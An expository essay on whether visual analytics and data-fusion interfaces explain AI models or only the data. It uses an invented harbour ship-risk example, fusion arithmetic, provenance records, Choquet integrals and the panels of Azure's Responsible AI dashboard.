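# Explaining data and explaining models: whether visual analytics tools count as explainable AI

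## Data, outputs and models as objects of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research and tools meant to make AI systems, or their outputs, understandable to people. Much of it reaches users as charts, maps and dashboards. A chart can show a process in the world, the data recorded about that process, or what a computer model does with the data. It may show the data very well while giving no information about the model, and people easily confuse the two when both appear on the same screen.

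Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a *phenomenon* any real-world process whose aspects of interest random variables can describe. *Data* are observations of the phenomenon. A machine-learning *model* is a mathematical function that a learning algorithm has tuned on data to predict further observations. For a harbour, the phenomenon is the movement of ships, the data are logged positions and registry entries, and a model might turn each ship's entries into a risk score, which is the model's *output*. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that data are already a model in a loose sense, since they express a partial view of the phenomenon and carry measurement errors and assumptions. A log of transponder signals, for instance, leaves out every boat without a transponder.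 Below, "model" means only the function that produces outputs.

*Visual analytics* is the use of interactive visual interfaces to support analytical reasoning, usually together with some computation. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes dashboards that help analysts interpret source data and understand models and predictions. A *fusion interface* combines data from several sources into one picture, such as a harbour map that plots radar tracks, transponder reports and registry details together. Neither term implies an explanation of a model. Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024), in *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, define interactive visualisation as visual representations of data that aid cognition, and people used such representations long before AI existed. Definitions of XAI vary, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues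 (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, state that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world".

### What is explained and what does the explaining

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It has two parts, which philosophers of science call the *explanandum*, the thing somebody wants explained, and the *explanans*, the thing that explains it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate XAI, gives an example from image recognition in which the explanandum is a neural network's classification of an image. The explanans is a heatmap, produced by an algorithm called Grad-CAM, that shows which regions of the image were important to the classification.

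Data can be the thing explained (the explanandum) or part of the explanation. When a harbour master asks why the log shows twice the usual traffic on a Tuesday, the data are the explanandum, and there may be no AI model involved. Sokol and Flach doubt that data can be explained in much depth without modelling assumptions. They argue that there may be little to offer beyond summary statistics, such as the share of each class, and descriptors, such as "the classes are balanced". They think even the summary statistics may not count as explanations.

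Data can also serve as the explanation. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) treats an AI explanation as information about what influences a model's decision, including evidence in the input and the training data. An officer who asks why a model scored a ship as risky might therefore be shown earlier ships from the training set, in which case data would answer a question about the model. Training-data attribution methods work this way. They trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do not examine the computation inside the model. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) separates the learning phase, with its objective and training data, from the phase in which the trained model makes predictions. Bad training records may explain why a model came out as it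 did without explaining how it scores a particular new ship.

A model can also help to explain the phenomenon that the data describe. Freiesleben and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real records of Portuguese school students to study how language skills relate to skill in mathematics. She first fits a straight line, whose slope of 0.77 means that one more point in Portuguese goes with about three-quarters of a point more in mathematics. A neural network using every available variable predicts better (its mean squared error on test data is 8.9, against 16.0 for the line), but its individual weights don't clearly correspond to anything about the students. Laura therefore analyzes the network as a whole by plotting its average prediction at each Portuguese grade.

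An auditor would read that plot to learn about the network, whereas Laura reads it to learn about students. For that purpose, she also needs grounds for thinking that the network approximates the best possible predictor, and an estimate of the error, which is wide for grades below 8 and above 17. Freiesleben and colleagues call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and insist that researchers keep them separate. Schuster and Boge accept that XAI can legitimately explain structures in the data as well as the model. If they are right, calling a tool "XAI" does not establish what it explains.

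### Two models behind one map

In an invented example, a port authority's map shows five ships, and a model marks some of them in red as risky. The authority could be running either of two models. Model A flags any ship whose transponder was silent for more than six hours. Model B does not use transponder data and flags any ship under the flag of Norland or Sudmark, two imaginary states.

| Ship | Flag | Hours silent | Model A | Model B |
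|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Norland | 9 | risky | risky |
| Birch | Norland | 7 | risky | risky |
| Cedar | Sudmark | 11 | risky | risky |
| Dogwood | Estria | 2 | clear | clear |
| Elm | Westmar | 0 | clear | clear |

Both models flag Alder, Birch and Cedar, so the map looks the same with either. An officer can zoom in, filter and open every ship's record. She may notice that all three red ships had long silences and that they sail under two particular flags. Both observations are true of the data, but she can't tell from them which one the model acts on.

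She can find out which model is running by changing a single input. She sets Cedar's silent period to two hours, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. Cedar loses its red mark under Model A but keeps it under Model B. Let *D* be today's records and *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> the two models. Since *f*<sub>A</sub>(*D*) = *f*<sub>B</sub>(*D*), nobody can determine which function is running from *D* and today's outputs alone. The altered record for Cedar lies outside *D*, and the two functions give different outputs for it.

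The example illustrates three classes of display. A *data display* shows recorded data, such as the ships' positions, their flags or a chart of silent periods, and would stay the same if the authority replaced the model. An *output display*, such as the red marks, shows what the model produced without explaining why. A *model explanation* describes what the output depends on or how the model computes it. Examples include the statement "Cedar would lose its mark if it had been silent for only two hours" and a printout of Model A's rule.

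The three classes used here are a working way to sort displays by what they deliver, not a standard taxonomy. Sokol and Flach draw a similar distinction between data, models and predictions, but theirs sorts the things that may need explaining. A prediction can be explained, but a red dot only reports it.

Dependence on the model is a necessary condition for a model explanation, and researchers can test for it by experiment. If a panel would look the same whatever model the authority ran, it gives a reader no more reason to think the authority is running Model A than Model B, or a model that flags ships at random. Suppose a card taped beside the screen reads "flags ships silent for over six hours". The card has the form of a model explanation, and it is true while Model A runs. But it is not connected to the software, so when the authority switches to Model B, the card will stay the same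 and become false.

Changing with the model is not sufficient to make something an explanation of it. A list of risk scores also changes with the model. If Model A were replaced by a model that flags ships over 200 metres long, different names would turn red, but the new list would give no more of a reason than the old one. The same is true of a version number in the corner of the screen. Hoque and colleagues distinguish transparency, or openness about what a system is (its architecture, its training data, how people developed it), from explainability, which concerns why it made specific decisions. A page on the model's architecture would change with the model, but the officer who read it still couldn't say why Cedar is red. Giving her the entire model and its training set might count as a complete explanation, but *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* observes that no human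 could understand it.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes that to explain a model *M* is to represent it in some chosen language, for a particular audience and purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate to the model, understandable to the audience and adequate to the purpose. The red marks represent the ships' status, not *M*, so they do not explain *M* under this definition. Whether a statement is about the model is separate from whether it is accurate. "The model goes by the ship's flag" is a claim about the model, and so belongs with model explanations, but it is false if Model A is running. An explanation that correctly reflects what the model does is usually called *faithful*.

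Displays that look alike can also belong to different classes. Suppose the dashboard shows five past ships next to Cedar's score. If the software picks the ships whose records are most similar to Cedar's, the panel would be the same under any model, so it is a data display, even though it resembles an explanation by example. If the software instead picks the training ships whose removal would most change Cedar's score, the panel holds information about the model. When the two panels look the same, a reader can tell them apart only by knowing how the software picks the ships.

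### One output or the whole model

Model explanations differ in scope. A *local* explanation explains a single prediction, while a *global* one explains the whole model, or, in the words of the thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), how the model "makes predictions across data points". The officer's experiment with Cedar was local because it showed that Cedar's silence affected Cedar's mark, but not whether the same is true for Dogwood. "Any ship silent for more than six hours turns red" is a global explanation.

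Sokol and Flach illustrate the relation with two standard plots. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the model's output for one case as one input varies over its range and the others stay fixed. A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves of all the cases. With "risky" as 1 and "clear" as 0, Cedar's ICE curve for silent hours under Model A is 0 up to six hours and 1 after that. The other four ships have the same curve, so the average is the same too. Under Model B, Cedar's curve is flat at 1, because no amount of silence changes its flag, and the average over the five ships is flat at 3/5.

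The average can hide what the individual curves show. A third invented model flags Norland ships when they have been silent for more than six hours, and all other ships when they have not. In a harbour with equal numbers of Norland and other ships, the partial dependence curve is flat at one half, which suggests that silence makes no difference, although passing six hours changes the result for every ship. A global summary may therefore be correct as an average but a poor guide to any one decision. The converse error is to mistake Cedar's explanation for the model's general rule.

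### Behaviour and internal computation

ICE curves, partial dependence and the rerun with Cedar's altered record all describe the model's behaviour in terms of its inputs and outputs. Other explanations describe what happens inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes a behavioural description, which summarises the input-output relation, from a mechanistic explanation, which names the intermediate variables that produce it. The text adds that a mechanistic explanation should predict new examples and be testable by intervening on the model's internals.

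A rerun could separate Models A and B because they agreed on five ships and disagreed elsewhere. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run very different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. If the models behaved identically on every possible input, no rerun could tell them apart. If they matched only on a finite test set, the shortcut may fail on the first unfamiliar case. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues place feature attribution, which scores each input by its importance, outside mechanistic work. It identifies which inputs matter but not how the model gets from them to the output.

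A well-known demonstration is *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which studied neural networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It describes two algorithms that such networks use. Both start by placing each number as a point on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two points' angles, which requires the network to multiply. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which generally gives a point inside the circle, and then determines which pair of opposite slices contains that point. This step needs only absolute values, which common network layers compute easily. Both algorithms give the same correct sums, so the sums alone do not show which one a network uses.

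Pizza and clock networks may be less different than they appear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the pizza networks and argues that, despite low-level differences, its neurons carry out the same abstract procedure as a clock network, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a result about recovering a number from its remainders). Whether two networks "compute the same way" then depends on how finely one describes the computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that mechanisms nest inside mechanisms and that no single level is the uniquely correct one. They also consider a sharp split between behavioural and mechanistic study misleading at best, because researchers often learn what an internal part does by altering it and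 watching the output.

Both kinds of account count as model explanations in the sense used here, and which one a person needs depends on the job. Sokol and Flach use the example of a light switch. To operate it, a person needs to know that flipping it lights the bulb. Understanding the circuit is additional knowledge that also helps with other circuits. An officer who wants to contest Cedar's red mark can do a good deal with the fact that the threshold is six hours of silence. An engineer who has to predict how a neural network will handle a kind of vessel absent from the log has more reason to look inside the network.

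## What a data fusion interface shows at each stage

Before a ship appears as a single dot on the harbour map, software adjusts several measurements to a common time, infers that they belong to one vessel and merges them. It calculates the risk score afterwards. Any of these steps may use its own model, so an officer who wants an explanation has to know which step she is asking about.

GlobalSpec's *Smart Technologies* gives an early standard definition of data fusion as the automatic detection, association, correlation, estimation and combination of data from one or more sources. Engineers often sort this work into numbered levels, but *Reclassifying Fusion* counts at least ten naming schemes in use at once, and "Level 2" can mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion, so the table names each stage by its task. "Model" here includes both hand-written formulas and trained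 networks.

| Stage | What the user sees | Model at work | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Radar echoes, transponder reports, images | None for raw readings; often a learned detector for images | What in the image led the detector to mark a ship |
| Alignment | Positions at one common time | An interpolation formula, sometimes a forecast | The formula and the reports it used |
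| Matching | One symbol in place of two | A distance rule or a neural network | The distances and cut-off, or what the network's matches depend on |
| Combining | One position, perhaps with an error margin | A weighted average or a learned rule | The weights, or the learned rule's parameters |
| Scoring | A number | Usually a learned model | What the score depends on |
| Display | The finished map | A rule that turns scores into colours | The legend |

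### From raw reports to one ship

Most maritime systems start from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the transponder signal a ship uses to broadcast its identity and position. Crews can falsify this signal, so operators add other sources. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026), a paper on matching AIS to radio emissions detected from space, lists optical and radar satellite images among the common additions. A raw AIS message is a data display. If a neural network drew a box around a ship in a camera image, the box is already an output display, because it doesn't show what in the image the network responded to.

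The sources rarely report at the same moment. Suppose AIS puts a ship 4.0 km from the harbour at noon and 4.6 km away a minute later, and a satellite takes an image twenty seconds after noon. Linear interpolation puts the ship 4.2 km from the harbour at that moment. No instrument measured that distance, but the two AIS reports and the formula fully explain it.

Forecasts are harder to recognise on a screen. *Multi-Modal Graph Neural Network-Inspired Vessel Identification and Tracking for UAV-Based Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes a drone system that interpolates AIS data to one-second steps and warps infrared images to line up with visible-light ones. To work in real time, it also predicts each ship's next position, then returns to real AIS data when a new report arrives. If an interface drew predicted and reported positions with the same symbol, the officer could mistake a prediction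 for an observation.

Next, the software matches radar echoes to AIS reports. *NavEYE* (2026), a system for intelligent surface vehicles, compares their position, speed and course. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance for each pair, which is roughly their difference relative to the expected error. It drops pairs that fall outside a limit, called a gate, and builds a table showing how closely the remaining pairs match.

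As a one-dimensional example, suppose one sensor places a ship at 10 km with an error variance of 1, and another places a ship at 12 km with a variance of 4. (Variance measures how widely a sensor's errors spread.) If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 5. Dividing the 2 km difference by its standard deviation, √5, gives a distance of about 0.9, so a gate set at 3 accepts the pair. The same gate would also accept readings 6 km apart, which could easily come from two ships. The officer would see one dot in both cases. To check the match, she would need to see the distance, the gate and the rejected candidates.

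*Graph Learning-Driven Multi-Vessel Association* (2025) reviews older probabilistic methods for joining radar and AIS. Some systems learn the matching instead. *Pairing AIS with RF* cites a deep neural network that aligns AIS with tracks from shore radar. A list of distances between the points doesn't explain a network's match, because the network may have relied on something else.

### Combining two readings

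Suppose the match was right and both readings, 10 km and 12 km, belong to the same ship. A standard rule weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, so that the more precise sensor counts for more:

*w*<sub>1</sub> = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

*w*<sub>2</sub> = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

fused distance = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 km

fused variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

A panel that shows the weights explains this rule completely, because anyone can use them to recompute the 10.4 km and work out the result for other readings from the same sensors. For example, if the second sensor had read 17 km, the result would have been 11.4 km.

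An overlay with marks at 10 and 12 km does not explain how the software combines the two readings. The marks would look the same if the software took the plain average (11 km) or ignored the weaker sensor (10 km). Adding a third mark at 10.4 km rules out both, but a crude rule that always adds 0.4 km to the first reading would also put the mark there. If the officer already knows that the software uses a weighted average, she can work out that the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but most of the explanation then comes from her prior knowledge.

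The weights show what the rule does, but not whether it suits these sensors. The rule assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If a shared fault gave the errors a correlation of 0.5, the same weights would produce a true variance of 1.12, which is higher than the first sensor's alone, and it would be best to ignore the second sensor entirely. The screen would still show a variance of 0.8. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a paper on human-robot collaboration, reviews fusion methods that account for such dependence. Some accumulate evidence when sensors observe at separate times but only average it when the sensors observe the same outcomes.

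The fusion rule may also change while the officer watches. *NavEYE* uses one procedure when AIS and radar are both available, another when one drops out, and passes a single sensor's track straight through when that sensor has been the only source for a while. A panel showing the weights would have to change with the rule to stay faithful.

If the port authority then feeds the fused distance, the ship's flag and its hours of silence into a learned risk model, and the model returns a score of 0.9, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 still explain the 10.4 km. They are therefore a model explanation of the fusion rule. For the score, they are a data display, because they would stay the same if the authority replaced the risk model. The overlay of the two readings explains neither the fusion rule nor the score. As with Cedar, the officer could find out whether distance contributed to the 0.9 by rerunning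 the risk model with only that input changed.

The display stage adds another small rule, such as showing scores above 0.7 in red. A legend fully explains the colour but not how the score was produced.

### What a provenance record answers

*Provenance* is the record of which sources and processing steps produced an item of information. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes a standard format for such records, called PROV, which has three basic types of item. *Entities* are things such as reports and tasks, *activities* are events or actions, and *agents* are the people, vehicles or software components responsible. Links between these items record how each entity came about.

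A military system called AIM (Allied IMPACT), with which one operator can supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles, uses PROV to generate explanations. Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe the method in "But Why?", a paper in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers. In their example an intelligence report changes, and the system suggests that the operator reconsider an air vehicle's task. The explanation takes five steps:

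1. A recording component listens to the central hub through which the parts of AIM exchange messages, and logs what happens as PROV records.
2. Starting from the suggested reassessment, a program follows the links back to everything that produced or influenced it.
3. The program arranges the results as a tree, with the main point at the top and supporting detail below. It uses Rhetorical Structure Theory, an account of how the parts of a text relate to one another.
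4. It prunes the tree to suit what the operator already knows and how busy she is.
5. An animated narrator recounts the sequence while a table gives the timeline and a map highlights the places involved.

The operator learns that the suggestion followed from the new report, and which components handled the information in between. She can also follow the links forward to see what else the report affected. This is useful because one changed fact may alter the fused picture, the limits on the vehicles and the available tasks, and an ordinary map doesn't show these connections.

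If one component were a learned threat classifier, the record would show that the classifier received the report and then raised the threat level, but not which part of the report caused the increase or whether the level would have risen without it. In the harbour example, if the software passes each ship's full record to whichever model is running, the provenance of Cedar's red mark differs between the two models only in the model's name.

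In *Provenance narratives and visualisation to support understanding and trust*, Cunningham, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues extended the AIM work with an interactive timeline. They present their explanations' independence from the individual AI components as an advantage. It is one for engineers, because the method works without access to a component's internals, but it also means that the narrative can't explain why a component produced its output. They also acknowledge that a shortened narrative may leave out details that would help a user judge how far to trust a result. Their demonstration used a deliberately simple case, and neither paper reports testing whether the narratives improved operators' understanding.

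A keynote at WEBIST (2020), a conference on web technologies, quotes guidance in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office expects PROV, a data model for provenance, to help extract explanations about "the pipeline around an AI model". Lange, in *Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust*, treats tracking decisions as a foundation for transparency and accountability, but calls PROV "spare" and adds knowledge of the application to turn its records into explanations.

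Provenance can also be used to explain a model. In *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024) propose a system that uses a provenance graph to compute explanations of machine-learning models. They use the graph to separate explanation from the model itself because, they write, existing XAI tools are often closely tied to one model and repeat calculations. The XAI computation that runs on the graph explains the model. A fusion interface might show a list of sources and steps beside a ship, but the list doesn't include that computation.

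### Fusion rules built to be explained

Some researchers have tried to make the combining step readable even when a system learns it from data. Islam, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks*, object that neural networks usually combine their sources in a way that is spread through the network and poorly understood. They build a network that computes a formula called the Choquet integral, so that each learned number has a known meaning.

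The Choquet integral is a weighted average whose weights depend on which source gives the higher value. With two sources reporting *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the rule needs two numbers, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, for the worth of each source alone:

if *h*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *h*<sub>2</sub>, the result is *g*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *g*<sub>1</sub>)*h*<sub>2</sub>

if *h*<sub>2</sub> > *h*<sub>1</sub>, the result is *g*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *g*<sub>2</sub>)*h*<sub>1</sub>

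Two image classifiers report how confident they are that a picture shows a ship, and the rule for combining their reports uses *g*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and *g*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2. If the first reports 0.9 and the second 0.4, the combined confidence is 0.75. If they swap values, it is 0.50, because the rule gives little weight to the second classifier when it is the more confident one. Setting both *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> to 1 gives the maximum of the two reports, setting both to 0 gives the minimum, and setting both to 0.5 gives the mean. These two numbers specify the whole rule, just as the weights 0.8 and 0.2 specify theirs.

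The rule needs a value for every group of sources, so the number of values grows quickly, and ten sources have 1,024 groups. Islam and colleagues therefore summarise the rule with indices that estimate each source's share of the total importance, whether two sources complement or duplicate each other, and how close the rule is to a maximum, minimum or mean.

Islam and colleagues tried this on seven neural networks that classify aerial and satellite images. On one benchmark the fused system reached 97.4% accuracy, against 96.5% for the best single network. The indices showed that the learned rule was close to a plain average, with each network's share near one seventh. When they fused only three networks and learned a separate rule for each kind of scene, the shares became very uneven. GoogLeNet had 0.69 of the importance for bridges but only 0.32 for mountains, where ResNet50 had 0.64. They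 ask why the networks' importance varies by scene, but this can't be determined from the indices, which describe how the rule combines the networks' outputs and not what happens inside the networks.

One of their indices, which measures how often the training examples rank the sources in the same order, revealed a fault in the data. A single order dominated because most networks assigned complete confidence to their answers on most images, so the values tied and the software fell back on its default order. The training data therefore contained little from which to learn how to resolve disagreements. Murray, Aminul Islam and colleagues had introduced such tools as "data-centric" XAI in *Explainable AI for understanding decisions and data-driven optimization of the Choquet integral* (2018). In *Explainable AI for the Choquet Integral* (2020), Murray, Islam and colleagues ask about the quality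 of the inputs, how the rule combines them, the quality of the training data, and how far to trust an output. The second question is about the model and the third is about the data, although the quality of the training data also affects how much confidence the learned rule deserves.

A chart can give this kind of explanation. Kakula, Pinar and colleagues (2020), in *Visualization and Analysis Tools for Explainable Choquet Integral Regression*, trained Choquet models on real data and visualised what the models had learned. If the authority retrained the rule and its parameters changed, a plot of those parameters would change too and would show how the rule treats its sources. Such plots may still not help an officer on watch much. Murray, Anderson and Havens (2021), in *Actionable XAI for the Fuzzy Integral*, concede that such explanations suit experts and that it is not always clear what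 to do with them.

### What defence and intelligence researchers claim

*A visual analytic framework for data fusion in investigative intelligence* (2014) argues that as fusion algorithms became more sophisticated, analysts lost sight of the process and had little control over the results or confidence in them. The paper proposes a framework based on visual analytics and human-centred fusion. Showing the fused result more clearly would not be enough to address the paper's concern, because analysts would still not see how the result was produced.

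In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, a paper sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Preece, Cerutti and colleagues (2019) explicitly call for explanations of models. They propose three layers of explanation. *Traceability* ties an explanation to the model's internal states, *justification* relates input features to the output, and *assurance* refers to the policies the system should follow.

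Preece and colleagues give the example of a public marketplace where software monitoring security cameras reports violent activity. The system then retrieves sound recordings of rhythmic chanting, and the combination suggests a harmless local dance. In one version, a person with local knowledge recognises the dance after the machine combines the video and sound. The fused display then helps someone understand what is happening. Explaining why the software classed the movements as violent is a separate task, for which Preece and colleagues use a technique that picks out the significant movements in the video.

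Braines's (2024) thesis, *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, also distinguishes fusion from explanation. It describes an environment in which analysts and software build up shared knowledge, and it treats explainability as a separate flow that makes a conclusion from a machine or a person more transparent. On this account, adding a machine's output to the shared workspace does not by itself explain that output.

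*Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 position paper by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues, makes a broader claim. One of its seven authors works at the Royal Military Academy in Belgium, and the others come from defence bodies, research institutes and a company in several NATO countries, and from a NATO agency. Lavigne and colleagues write that XAI can apply to "data, models and results", and that visual analytics can support "data explainability via data exploration" and help users understand why and how algorithms generate their results. They therefore count data exploration as part of XAI, alongside the explanation of models.

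The paper supports the two claims unevenly. For intelligence analysis, it describes analysts who drill down into details, trace provenance and set results in context. Existing fusion interfaces can support all of this without explaining a model. The paper also calls for displays of which sources an AI system prioritised, what patterns it detected and how it reached its conclusions. These displays would explain a model if they were faithful, but Lavigne and colleagues list visual representations that make AI models transparent as a research challenge still to be solved. They also criticise current cyber-security tools for raising alerts that contain only the detected indicator, without context. Showing related network records beside the alert would add context, but an analyst would still need an explanation of the detector to know why it raised the alert.

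## Sorting the panels of a mixed dashboard

A fusion map draws the results of several stages into one picture. Dashboards for people who build and check models usually keep such results in separate panels, which makes them easier to sort. The Responsible AI dashboard in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, a widely used example, has six main panels and works with models that make predictions from tables, such as a bank's records of loan applicants. People who want explanations of their models are likely to end up using it. Smith (2025) asked in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* where the explanation charts on another Azure page had gone, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the company had retired them and that users should move to this dashboard.

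To build a Responsible AI dashboard, a user supplies a model, a training set and a test set, according to Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights with YAML and Python*. Not every panel uses all three.

| Panel | Inputs | Algorithm | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Test records, with predictions if wanted | Counting and plotting | Tables, bar charts, scatter plots | Data display, or output display if it plots predictions |
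| Model overview | Predictions and true outcomes | Performance and fairness measures | Scores for each group | Output display |
| Error analysis | Input features and the model's errors | A decision tree, or a grid of one or two features | Groups with high error rates | Output display |
| Feature importance | The model and example records | A surrogate model, then SHAP | A score for each feature | Model explanation, by way of the surrogate |
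| Counterfactual what-if | The model and one record | A search for nearby records | Changes that alter the prediction | Model explanation |
| Causal analysis | Historical records | Double machine learning | Estimated effects on the real outcome | Explains the phenomenon |

### Records, scores and errors

In the data analysis panel, a bar chart of applicants' ages is a data display, while a chart of predicted approvals by age is an output display. Microsoft recommends the panel for diagnosing why a model makes errors, because it can show that a group is scarce in the data. Scarcity in the training data can explain why a model learned badly about a group, but the charts show the test set, and Microsoft does not require users to supply the same data that trained the model. A bank that sees few applicants under 25 in the charts has to assume that the training set had few of them too. To find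 out whether the shortage caused the errors, it would have to retrain the model with more young applicants.

The model overview compares predictions with recorded outcomes. If it shows 90% accuracy for one group and 80% for another, the bank has found a disparity but still has to find out what in the model produces it.

Error analysis is harder to classify. According to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the software trains a decision tree to separate the records the model got right from those it got wrong. A heat map groups the records by one or two features that the user chooses. For each group, the panel shows the error rate and the "error coverage", which is the group's share of all errors.

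Suppose the port authority's Model A, which flags ships silent for more than six hours, has flagged 100 ships, and later inspections show which flags were wrong. It was wrong about 8 of 20 fishing boats and 4 of 80 cargo ships. A heat map by vessel type would show fishing boats in dark red, with an error rate of 40% and an error coverage of two-thirds. But Model A doesn't use vessel type. It fails more often on fishing boats because their crews often switch off their transponders to hide good fishing grounds. The heat map correctly shows where the model fails, but an officer would be wrong to read it as showing what the model relies on, because errors depend on the world as well as on the model.

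The labels in this panel make the mistake easier. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* calls the error tree a "surrogate tree", although it imitates the pattern of the model's errors, not the model itself. The panel also lists each feature's "importance", which measures how much information the feature carries about the errors. In the harbour example, vessel type would have high importance in this panel but none in a faithful account of Model A.

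### Feature importance through a second model

The feature importance panel scores how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, either overall or for a single record. For tables, the software does not calculate the scores on the user's own model. Microsoft explains that it uses a *surrogate model*, a second model fitted to imitate the first:

1. The software runs the user's model on example records and collects the predictions.
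2. It trains a LightGBM model, which is a collection of decision trees, to reproduce those predictions.
3. It applies SHAP to the LightGBM model. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value.

The wizard in Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights in the studio UI* applies this method by default and needs no configuration, so a user may never learn that there is a surrogate. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic package*, the manual for the underlying software, explicitly describes the method as explaining the black-box model "using the surrogate model". Microsoft calls surrogates "intrinsically interpretable", but a LightGBM model may contain a hundred trees or more, so the dashboard needs SHAP to summarise it.

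The scores still count as a model explanation, because the surrogate learns from the user's model and a different model would generally lead to different scores. How faithful the scores are depends on the surrogate, which can match every prediction while relying on the wrong input. For example, a small tree that checks only whether a ship sails under the flag of Norland or Sudmark reproduces all of Model A's marks for the five ships from the harbour map, on which Models A and B agreed. SHAP would then give all the importance to the flag and none to the hours of silence, although Model A uses only silence. With thousands of ships, some under other flags would also have long silences, and this surrogate would make errors. The problem remains wherever two inputs nearly always vary together. Microsoft's list of the panel's elements does not include a score for how closely the surrogate matches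 the model.

The same panel can plot individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves of the model's predictions, which can expose a bad surrogate. If the bars showed no importance for silence at Cedar but Cedar's ICE curve jumped at six hours, the officer would know not to trust the bars. However, the ICE plot only works while the dashboard is connected to a running computer in Azure. Without that connection, she can still read the stored importance scores but loses an easy way to check them.

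Other dashboards use surrogates more widely. *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, from an older manual for the product Driverless AI, describes a dashboard that uses a random forest surrogate for both the feature importance plot and the partial dependence plot. Partial dependence normally involves rerunning the model itself with altered inputs, but here the software reruns the surrogate, and the curve looks no different.

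### Two kinds of what-if

The counterfactual panel works on the model directly. In Microsoft's example, an applicant called Taylor would have obtained a loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. The method behind the panel comes from Microsoft's *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE) for ML*, which holds that such examples should suggest feasible actions and differ from one another. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* lists three ways of finding them:

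- Random search samples points near the applicant and keeps those that the model would decide differently.
- Genetic search also tries to stay close to the applicant, change few features and produce varied examples.
- KD-tree search returns the nearest real records in the training set that have the desired prediction.

Random search, the default, may miss smaller changes. If it never sampled $8,000, that amount might also have been enough for Taylor, though the statement about $10,000 would still be true of the model. KD-tree search uses the model's predictions to choose a list of past applicants. The list looks like a data display, but it could be different under another model.

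The causal panel estimates how a change in some factor (the *treatment*) would affect a real outcome. It does not query the deployed model. Microsoft describes the effects as "purely a data property" and a trained model as optional. The dashboard software still requires a model, but for a causal analysis Microsoft suggests supplying scikit-learn's `DummyClassifier` or `DummyRegressor`. These placeholders ignore their inputs when making predictions, so they could contribute nothing to the estimate.

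The panel does fit models of its own, by a method called double machine learning. One model predicts the outcome from the controls, which are other factors that may influence both treatment and outcome. A second predicts the treatment from the same controls, and a final step combines the two. Microsoft's sample data concern programmers' access to the language model GPT-2. Suppose the outcome is an access score, the treatment is the number of GitHub code repositories to which a programmer has contributed, and the control is years of experience. With invented numbers for two programmers:

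| | Repositories: predicted | Actual | Score: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programmer | 8 | 11 | 60 | 66 |
| Second programmer | 5 | 4 | 50 | 48 |

The first programmer has 3 more repositories and 6 more points than experience predicts, and the second has 1 fewer and 2 fewer. In the simplest version of the method, the effect is the slope of a line through these differences:

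effect = (3 × 6 + (−1) × (−2)) / (3² + (−1)²) = 20 / 10 = 2

After allowing for experience, each additional repository is associated with 2 more points. To call this a causal effect, the analyst must also assume that the data include every factor that influences both repositories and access. The calculation uses recorded scores, not the deployed model's predictions. In Microsoft's sample dashboard, the panel recommends that 658 programmers contribute to more repositories. The recommendation would be the same even if the deployed model did not use repositories.

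Microsoft separates the two panels clearly in its overview, where causal analysis gives "data-driven insights" and counterfactuals give "model-driven insights". The distinction is less clear in the setup wizard, where Microsoft states that causal analysis does not require a model but describes the profile that runs it as a way to "understand and debug erroneous data cohorts in your machine learning model".

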